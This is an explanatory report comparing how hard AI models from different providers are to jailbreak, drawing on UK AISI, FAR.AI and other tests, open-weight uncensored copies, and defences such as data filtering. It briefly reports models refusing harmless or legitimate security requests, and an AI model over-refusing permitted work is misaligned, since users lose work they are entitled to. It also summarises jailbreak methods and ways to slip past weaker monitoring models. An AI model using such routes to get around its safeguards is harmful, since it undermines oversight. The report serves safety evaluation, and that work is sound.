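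TechCrunch's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's automated test with text and 9.6% worse on the test with images. In Pan and colleagues' tests of combined inputs, the next Flash model improved while the next Pro model did worse. Google and OpenAI use different requests and graders, so their published scores can be used to track changes in each company's models but not to measure the gap between the companies.

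### Other repeated attacks

Anthropic's models have also become both more and less resistant to attacks from one release to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to run matching attacks on three of them. Claude Fable 5 resisted much better than Claude Opus 4.8, but the minor update Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, Fable 5 on requests for information, and Fable 5.1 on requests where persuasion helped. An average over all requests would therefore depend on how many of each kind the test included.

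Some studies find steadier progress. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models, and found that newer models in each family were generally harder to attack. It counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave concrete and complete harmful content, so changes in how politely models refuse would not have affected the result. But the methods were already public, so developers may have patched newer models against them.

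Newer models may also be harder to fool with altered pictures. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions and asked models whether the two matched. Under the strongest attack, the error rate fell from 72.8% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 34.6% for GPT-5 Nano, and from 72.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 49.5% for GPT-5 Mini. This test measures whether a model misreads a picture, not whether it gives harmful help. A model that reads pictures more accurately could be easier to attack with a request written legibly in a picture.

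The largest apparent improvement is in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, where the average loss of safety under attack for text was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.6 points in version 1.0. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against reading this as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judges all differ between the versions. Version 1.0 includes several large models that lost little or no safety under attack, and three of them, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, did better under attack than without it.

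## Expert attacks measured in hours and dollars

The repeated tests of model releases measure how often attacks succeed. A skilled, persistent attacker may eventually break every model. Success rates would then no longer distinguish the providers, but the effort needed still might. UK AISI measures that effort in hours of expert work, and FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures it in dollars.

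### Effort and success rates

Suppose a tester needs eight hours to break one provider's model and twelve minutes to break another's. Both models have an attack success rate of 100%, but the first took 40 times as long to break. Automated tests usually leave out this difference in effort too. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual rate counts a success after one query the same as one that used the whole budget.

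*TRACE* (2026) calculates a cost per success instead:

cost per success = average effort per request / ASR.

An attacker who sends an average of 12 queries per request and succeeds on 40% of requests needs an average of 30 queries for each success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting successes against the number of tries.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale in November 2026 that rates the two separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Its four criteria closely match those Anthropic proposed when it redeployed Fable 5. Under the scale, a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find could still get a low rating if other tools offer the same help.

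### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that made the earlier model answer requests about biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

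The report doesn't name the models or say whether one company made both. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the increase happened "between model generations", which suggests that one model was the successor of the other. If the models came from different companies, part of the 40-fold increase would be a difference between providers rather than progress.

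Each of these times also seems to come from a single search, so luck affects the comparison. If two models were equally hard to break and the attacker had the same chance of success in every minute, one search would still take at least ten times as long as the other in about 18% of pairs, and at least 40 times as long in about 5%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 40-fold increase, especially as the later model required a new attack. A tenfold difference between two single searches would be much weaker evidence that the models differ.

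Differences between providers were about that large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The institute's report makes a similar comparison for biological misuse alone, so the gap probably isn't due to testing different kinds of requests.

The category of request mattered even more within a single model. Davies described one that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. If tested only on those other requests, it might have seemed no harder to break than another provider's model that took 30 minutes for biological misuse.

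Davies says the gap between categories exists because companies deliberately invested in safeguards for a narrow set of requests. The UK AI Security Institute adds that some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, may cover only one category. It also says that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking harmless requests.

Attack times from different dates are hard to compare because the attackers also improve. Davies says his team has responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. The 40-fold figure may therefore understate how much the safeguards improved.

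### Capability and resistance

UK AISI found that more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better on average in a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This suggests that building more capable models would do little by itself to help providers with weak safeguards catch up.

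The contest measured success rates rather than hours, so it doesn't show how capability affects the effort an expert needs. Davies nevertheless compares the contest data with the 40-fold increase, which he credits to investment in safeguards, and notes that the contest data shows nothing similar.

A model's greater capability can help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a conversation in a language or encoding that the model can interpret but a weaker monitoring model cannot. A picture or recording that a text filter cannot check may create a similar mismatch.

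### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. A program combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced attacker put together another 500.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a few requests and continued only with the promising attacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. GPT-5.4 Mini judged whether each reply was relevant, gave usable help and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist, but nobody checked whether those details were correct.

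Without a jailbreak, the models looked similar. The researchers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply met their criteria. Claude answered none of the 360 requests, GPT and Gemini one each, and Grok 15. The random attacks then produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok, 18 for Gemini and none for Claude or GPT. The money spent works out to about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

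The researchers also made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tries the rest on about 100 to confirm that they are reliable. The cost is roughly

price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy.

Redundancy is 1 if the working attacks are all different and higher if many are variants of one idea. For example, if a query costs $0.02, each candidate takes 20 queries on average, and one candidate in 50 works, the cost is $20, or $40 with a redundancy of 2. The table gives the estimates for random attacks.

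| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

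The $14,200 is a lower bound and is the same in all 12 cases where the search failed, so it reflects how far the researchers searched more than how strong each model is. It can't be used to tell whether Claude or GPT is safer. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would. The rate was 63 in 1,000 for Grok, at least 21 times as high, and 18 in 1,000 for Gemini, at least 6 times as high.

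FAR.AI describes the difference in cost as more than a hundredfold. That is true of Grok's $58, but Gemini's $278 is about a fiftieth of the $14,200 lower bound. The gap also depends on the attacker's method. A cyber jailbreak for Gemini costs an estimated $6,200, nearly half the lower bound, if the attacker skips the cheap first test. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

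The order of the domains is less certain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the detailed estimate, cyber is the most expensive to attack of the four domains in which Grok failed.

A high cost also does not necessarily mean strong safeguards. The formula includes the provider's price per query, so a company that doubled its prices would appear twice as secure. It leaves out the attacker's time, the work of building the tools and the risk of an account ban. According to the announcement, the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

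Differences in the test conditions probably don't explain the results. Claude and GPT used less reasoning than the other two models in the first stage, which should have made them easier to break. The automatic judge missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also labelled, but it missed them at almost the same rate for Gemini and an earlier Grok model. In 200 replies from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, people found no successful jailbreaks.

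### Protection concentrated in a few domains

Biology is the only domain in which all four models withstood the attacks, and the only one in which all four services blocked most plain requests before the model replied. The table gives the share blocked, averaged over FAR.AI's two sets of requests.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
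| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The companies seem to agree that biology needs a filter, but not on which other domains need one. A filter at this stage is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the chemistry attacks although its filter blocked hardly any of them, so its other safeguards must have stopped them. Grok blocked 39% of chemical requests, yet by the detailed estimate chemistry was its cheapest domain to break.

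The judge may also have made the biology safeguards look stronger than they were, because it missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks in the labelled sample. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5.

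### Signs of a growing gap

Timm and colleagues tested two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI with the same 1,500 attacks. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. Grok 4.5 had none of the biological jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Random search also found more jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. The test could not detect any improvement by Anthropic or OpenAI because their earlier models already had the best possible scores.

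The gap between providers may have narrowed in biology, as the weaker providers caught up, and widened in domains such as cyber, where the leaders extended their protection. In UK AISI's 2025 results, a model that took five hours to break for biology took ten minutes for other requests, so even strong providers had little protection outside biology. By July 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood FAR.AI's attacks in all five domains, while Google's and SpaceXAI's withstood them only in biology.

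This evidence suggests divergence but is not firm. UK AISI's experts could revise their attacks, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. UK AISI also didn't name the models it tested, and its "other requests" may have covered milder harms than FAR.AI's. The timing is consistent with investment explaining the divergence. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards followed more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

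Appen's finding that four companies converged doesn't contradict this, because Appen used prompts covering a broader range of harms and counted even mildly harmful replies. A provider can guard a few severe domains closely while answering more borderline requests elsewhere. The split in FAR.AI's results also doesn't match the top tier of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since Google's model was broken for under $300.

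### Pictures and sound

Neither organisation published separate results for images or sound. The safeguards chapter of UK AISI's report mentions no attacks that used images or sound. FAR.AI's techniques included turning text into a picture, but Timm and colleagues don't report how well this worked, and they mention no audio attacks.

The results still reveal something about multimodal services, because an attacker can choose the cheapest input:

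cost of breaking the service = the lowest of the costs by text, picture and sound.

Accepting pictures and sound cannot make a text attack more expensive. Someone with FAR.AI's tools could therefore break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for at most about the estimated cost, however well their safeguards handle other inputs. Breaking Claude or GPT could cost less than the $14,200 estimated for text if another input were easier to attack, for example if a recording could get past their safeguards for $500.

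Pictures and sound could narrow the gap between providers by giving attackers a way into the best-defended models that takes little time or money. In Derner and Batistič's tests, GPT-4.1-mini had the strongest safeguards against typed requests but the weakest against pictures. However, filters that check a model's reply work for any kind of input, so a provider with good ones may keep its lead. Repeating FAR.AI's test with spoken requests and photographs would show which effect is larger.

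### Attacker skill and later models

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because they cost too much to run on this scale. Cisco's results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that such attacks may work on models that resist fixed ones. МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a second-hand account, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break. If that is right, a skilled attacker can break the model, but the cost is unknown.

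The attacker's skill also changes how much the weaker models differ. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 77% were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random attacks. Grok's rate was 3.5 times Gemini's with random attacks but 1.7 times with the expert's. One person designed all 500, so another expert might have found a different ratio.

The services may have changed since the test. FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted findings before publication, which let them start working on fixes. It also promised to add new models as they appeared, but as of November 2026 its announcement still contained only the July results, and no later edition seems to have come out.

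Other rankings suggest that a provider's position can change quickly. In August 2026, the security company F5 ranked Grok 4.5 last for security in *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). A later edition of its ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 High third, with a score of 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00. F5 uses its own attacks and scoring, so its scores don't show what a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.7 would cost.

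Google's position depends on the kind of attack as well as the date. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of AI risks that Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Google may have improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, or it may protect users from outsiders better than it stops users from getting harmful help. Testing Gemini 4 Argon with FAR.AI's attacks would help separate these explanations.

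## Open-weight models and their modified copies

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it and publish the result, so versions of the same model can have many different safety levels. A ranking of providers gives each model only one. Official tests usually measure the version that the developer released, but a person with harmful intent can pick a copy that no longer refuses anything.

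### What release changes

When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it cut off every user at once and later restored access with a new classifier. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off every user or make them all use a new classifier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) notes that a developer can slow the spread of a dangerous model by stopping further downloads, but can't take back the copies that people already have.

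Suppose Birch, the invented provider from the first section, publishes the weights of its second model. On Birch's own service, attacks succeed 20% of the time. Without the service's filters, the rate might be 35%. A hospital might retrain its copy for safety and lower the rate to 10%, while someone else might remove the refusals and publish a copy with a rate of 95%. Alder's closed model has a rate of 5%, so the gap between the two companies ranges from 5 to 90 percentage points, depending on which copy of Birch's model is compared.

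An attacker will choose the copy with its safeguards removed. Its rate of harmful responses is already close to the maximum, so the gap between it and Alder's model can hardly grow unless Alder's safeguards improve. However, such copies could still do more harm as the models they are made from become more capable.

Retraining can make a copy safer, but it can also make it refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured refusals of harmful requests from Apple's VLSU benchmark before and after further safety training. The refusal rate rose from 78.0% to 92.9% when the task was to answer a question about a picture, and from 9.7% to 96.5% when it was to locate something in the picture. In a separate test, refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 15.3% to 24.7%. The paper also cites a different safety-training method that raised a Qwen3-VL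 model's refusals of harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%.

Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports weakened safeguards in agents that process images, and cites earlier work in which training compromised a language model's safety even when users did not intend it. A business that adapts a model should therefore test the adapted copy rather than rely on the developer's scores.

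### The 15-fold comparison

The best-known figure on this subject is that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. It appears in FAR.AI's written summary of Davies's talk. In the talk, Davies said only that he had seen "much, much less progress" where attackers can manipulate the weights.

A chart in a report by the UK AI Security Institute shows that its experts needed 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours for a closed one, which is 15 times as long. The institute counted a jailbreak if it reliably extracted prohibited information with roughly the same accuracy as a similar model without safeguards would give. It labels the difference "+10x" and doesn't name either model.

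The institute deliberately chose a well-defended closed model for the comparison. Another closed model in the same chart took 30 minutes to break for biological misuse, only one and a half times as long as the open-weight model. The institute notes that attack times for open-weight models are similar to those for less well-defended providers. The 15-fold figure therefore reflects how much one company had invested in its safeguards as well as the effect of publishing weights.

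Luck could also have contributed if each time comes from a single search. By the same calculation as for the 40-fold increase, the times for two equally hard models would differ at least 15-fold in about one in eight cases.

On the other hand, the figure may understate the difference for a real attacker. It measures the time to find a jailbreak, and the institute does not say whether its experts altered the weights. An attacker who downloads a copy with its safeguards already removed doesn't need to find a jailbreak.

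### Tests of named models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted instructions.

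CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the results leave out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. That is a fair test of what a downloader gets, but it may exaggerate the difference between the companies' services. The announcement also has a political purpose. In it, the US commerce secretary presents the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

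One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If the 8% is a simple average over the four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused them all. Much of the gap would then be between DeepSeek and OpenAI rather than between open and closed models.

Test results for DeepSeek's next generation of models support this reading. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that the testers made directly, but attacks requiring little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the previous model, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek could still train the new model against known attacks after publishing the older model's weights.

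*Guardrails Under Test* (2026) covers more developers. It reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested 23 open-weight and four closed models. The testers sent each request once, as text and without a jailbreak, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. The article concludes that the main divide in safety is not between open and closed models.

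This conclusion holds for direct requests to unmodified models. It may not hold under attack, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a perfect record on direct requests but did much worse when attacked. Compliance in the pilot also depended on the user's stated purpose. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared an intent to cause harm, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

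Attacks spread over long conversations seem to get past the safeguards of the weakest models, both open-weight and closed. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports attack success rates of up to 92.78% on open-weight models, and the highest rate in Cisco's later test of closed models was 88.3%. Some closed models had much lower rates, down to 7.9%.

The clearest contrast between open-weight and closed models comes from tests by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. The two models come from companies at opposite ends of the range of safeguards, so the result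 can't show how much of the contrast is due to openness.

The official comparisons include no separate results for pictures. In the academic and commercial picture tests described earlier, neither open-weight nor closed models consistently ranked higher. These tests all used the original models, so they can't show how modified copies respond to pictures.

### Altered copies in public collections

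Altered models are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The number of new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for some audiences. They averaged 15,461 downloads, but one had over 2.5 million, so a typical one probably had far fewer than the average. Download counts also don't show how many people used a model, or for what.

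*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched the same site in a different way and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates it linked to the removal of safeguards.

| | Repositories on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Models merged from several others | 547 |
| Training data for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

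Compressed copies take up less memory and run on cheaper hardware. They outnumber the originals by more than two to one, so deleting an original from the site would often leave copies behind. The study also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

The similar totals don't show that growth has stopped, because the earlier study counted models and the later one counted repositories, including training data and many copies of the same model. At the March 2025 rate of 872 a month, the earlier total would have doubled in just over 13 months.

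The available measurements suggest that alteration removes nearly all refusals. Two of the 27 models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot were copies whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of replies were full refusals. The article also cites an experiment that reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI got past the protections of all 21 open-weight models they altered, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

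These rates measure how often a model complies, and its answers may still be useless. *Guardrails Under Test* acknowledges that removing safeguards can reduce a model's performance, particularly for the largest models. But FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that the dangerous capabilities of Meta's Llama 3 models grew with model size once the researchers had removed the safeguards. The toolkit measures the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them.

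The pilot used only typed requests. Modifying a model to remove its safeguards probably also makes it refuse fewer requests presented as pictures, since many models already refuse those less reliably than text. Researchers could test this by giving original and modified vision-language models the same requests as text and as pictures, which would also show whether any protection specific to pictures survives.

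### Defences that travel with the weights

A developer who publishes weights can try to build protection into them, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A copy modified to stop refusing dangerous requests would then lack the knowledge to answer them.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with or without text related to biological threats, to test whether leaving it out would protect a model against hostile retraining. Earlier protections had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered model withstood 10,000 steps on more than 300 million tokens. The retraining material included up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology, according to the University of Oxford, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that filtering caused no significant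 loss of performance. Both institutions took part in the study.

This is the strongest evidence for any of these defences, but it covers only one subject and models far smaller than the leading ones. According to the institute's December 2025 report, it is still unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice. Filtering a web-sized collection is expensive, and mistakes let harmful text through or remove useful text. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than virology, because the skills for attacking software overlap with those for ordinary programming. Filtering also doesn't stop an attacker from giving the model the missing information, for example as photographs of pages.

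Results are less encouraging for biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that filtering was effective and selective for protein models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The durability reported in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore depend on the kind of model or on how much related knowledge remains in the training data.

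A second approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make a model's refusals or gaps in knowledge hard to undo. The UK AI Security Institute says in its 2025 overview that a few dozen training examples can undo the effects of current methods within minutes. The University of Waterloo's 21 successes out of 21 suggest that this had not changed much by 2026.

Developers can also publish a separate guard model that checks requests and replies, including pictures, but an attacker can run the main model without it. The institute still considers such filters useful against accidental harm and unskilled users, and for companies that build products on open-weight models. In Apple's VLSU benchmark, however, open-weight models were far worse than people at recognising harmful combinations of picture and text. A guard model that performed no better would miss many harmful pairs or block many harmless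 ones, though one trained for the task might do better.

The institute's researchers' best guess is that the two most important measures are filtering the training data and auditing the model with full access to its weights. In the audit, testers retrain the model before release to see how much harm a hostile user could do with it. This gives the developer a reason to delay or cancel the release, but it doesn't protect the model itself.

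### How far open models trail

A closed model's safeguards delay misuse only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Estimates of that delay range from four to eight months.

| Published by | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Leading models | Artificial Analysis index of general ability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Leading models | Length of tasks completed (METR) | up to 8 months |
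| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | under 7 months |

The first two rows use outside data that the UK AI Security Institute analysed. The institute suggests that developers trailing the leaders may tune their models more for well-known benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter on the index. Similarly, DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI's tests (2026), some of them not public, put it eight months behind.

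The July 2026 figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. The lag on network attacks is less certain because it rests on fewer tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on network attacks than its five-month lag on short tasks suggests. It scored below a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader in cybersecurity.

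Safeguards hardly interfered with these tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. Repeated attempts are also cheap with DeepSeek, as one long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, about 71 times as much.

In July 2026, the institute and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack successfully.

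The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do. Criminals using the public versions would face those safeguards, so an open-weight model that is months behind could still be more useful to them than a stronger closed model.

Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed unusually large advances in cybersecurity. If the lag of four to seven months also applied to them, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. The institute cautions that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. It regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

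### The case for publishing weights

Open weights made much of the research on multimodal safeguards possible. Gong and colleagues needed the weights to compare the internal vectors for pictures and text, and Schaeffer and colleagues needed them to test whether altered images transfer between models. Some of the UK AI Security Institute's safety research also requires them. Outsiders who test a closed service can see its replies but usually can't find out why a safeguard failed.

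Running a model locally protects users in ways that refusal rates don't measure. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' scans to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model without warning. Open models also let countries and organisations that will never train a leading model run one under their own laws. A company that checks its own software for weaknesses may prefer a model that does this work to one that refuses it, as Claude did in SaferAI's test.

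Defences can spread the same way altered copies do. Several studies described earlier judged replies with an open model, either Meta's Llama Guard 3 or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A small provider can use such a model as a filter instead of building its own, which could help weaker providers catch up. But adoption is voluntary, and people who want to misuse a model won't add a filter to it.

The balance between the benefits and risks of publishing weights depends on what the model can do. Removing a weak model's safeguards gives people little beyond what a search engine offers, while the model's users get all the benefits of openness. If a model can carry out a cyberattack largely by itself, removing its safeguards matters much more, and the developer can't reverse the decision to publish. *Guardrails Under Test* supports publishing weights despite its findings, but argues that developers should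 first test how well a model's refusals resist removal. It also points out that no major developer of open-weight models has publicly answered that question for its newest releases.

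## Why providers below the top tier may invest more or less in safeguards

Providers below the top tier may earn less from safeguards than the leaders do, but customers, laws and shared research can push them to catch up. These providers are not necessarily small. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the top tier in mid-2026, the second tier included Meta and Alibaba, which are among the world's largest companies, as well as start-ups such as Mistral.

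### The provider's choice

A provider that cares only about profit adds protection until the next unit costs more than the losses it avoids and the custom it wins. Let *x* be yearly spending on safeguards, *A*(*x*) the losses avoided and *W*(*x*) the profit from customers won. The provider chooses the *x* that maximises

*A*(*x*) + *W*(*x*) − *x*.

It keeps spending as long as another dollar brings back more than a dollar.

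Many safeguards cost about the same to develop however many customers a provider has. Suppose one provider, Alder, has revenue of $10 billion a year and another, Birch, has $200 million. Each can buy three layers of protection. The gains are avoided losses plus business won, and all the figures are invented.

| | Yearly cost | Gain to Alder | Gain to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made filter | $1 million | $100 million | $2 million |
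| Own classifier | $8 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| Expert testing team | $30 million | $40 million | $0.8 million |

Alder buys all three layers and Birch only the first, even if both companies' managers care equally about safety. The full set would cost Alder 0.39% of its revenue and Birch 19.5%.

The example assumes that gains from safeguards grow in proportion to revenue, which may be wrong in either direction. A scandal that would lose Alder a few customers could ruin Birch, so Birch may gain more from protection than the table shows. But Birch can't lose more than it owns. If misuse of its model did $1 billion of damage and Birch had $50 million, victims could recover at most $50 million, and Birch would have no financial reason to guard against the rest.

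### A race between developers

Competition can also reduce safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The variable *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

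Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives the follower *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can safely go up to

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

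With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses full safety if *e* is at most 0.2, a safety level of 0.5 if *e* is 0.4, and 0.2 if *e* is 1. When the leader chooses less than full safety, the follower's equilibrium level is lower than the leader's by exactly the size of the lead, Δ. In this version of the model, a bigger capability gap therefore lets the leader be more careful and widens the difference in safety between the two teams.

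Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between AI teams and found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, as does knowing more about each other's capabilities. But their model fits the market for AI services only loosely. The race has one prize, while many providers sell at the same time. The model also assumes that safety work slows teams down, which is truer of testing an AI model before release than of adding a filter afterwards. Finally, it assumes that a disaster hurts the winner as much as everyone else. A provider whose AI model helps a criminal may lose little, so it could have less reason to be careful than a team in the race.

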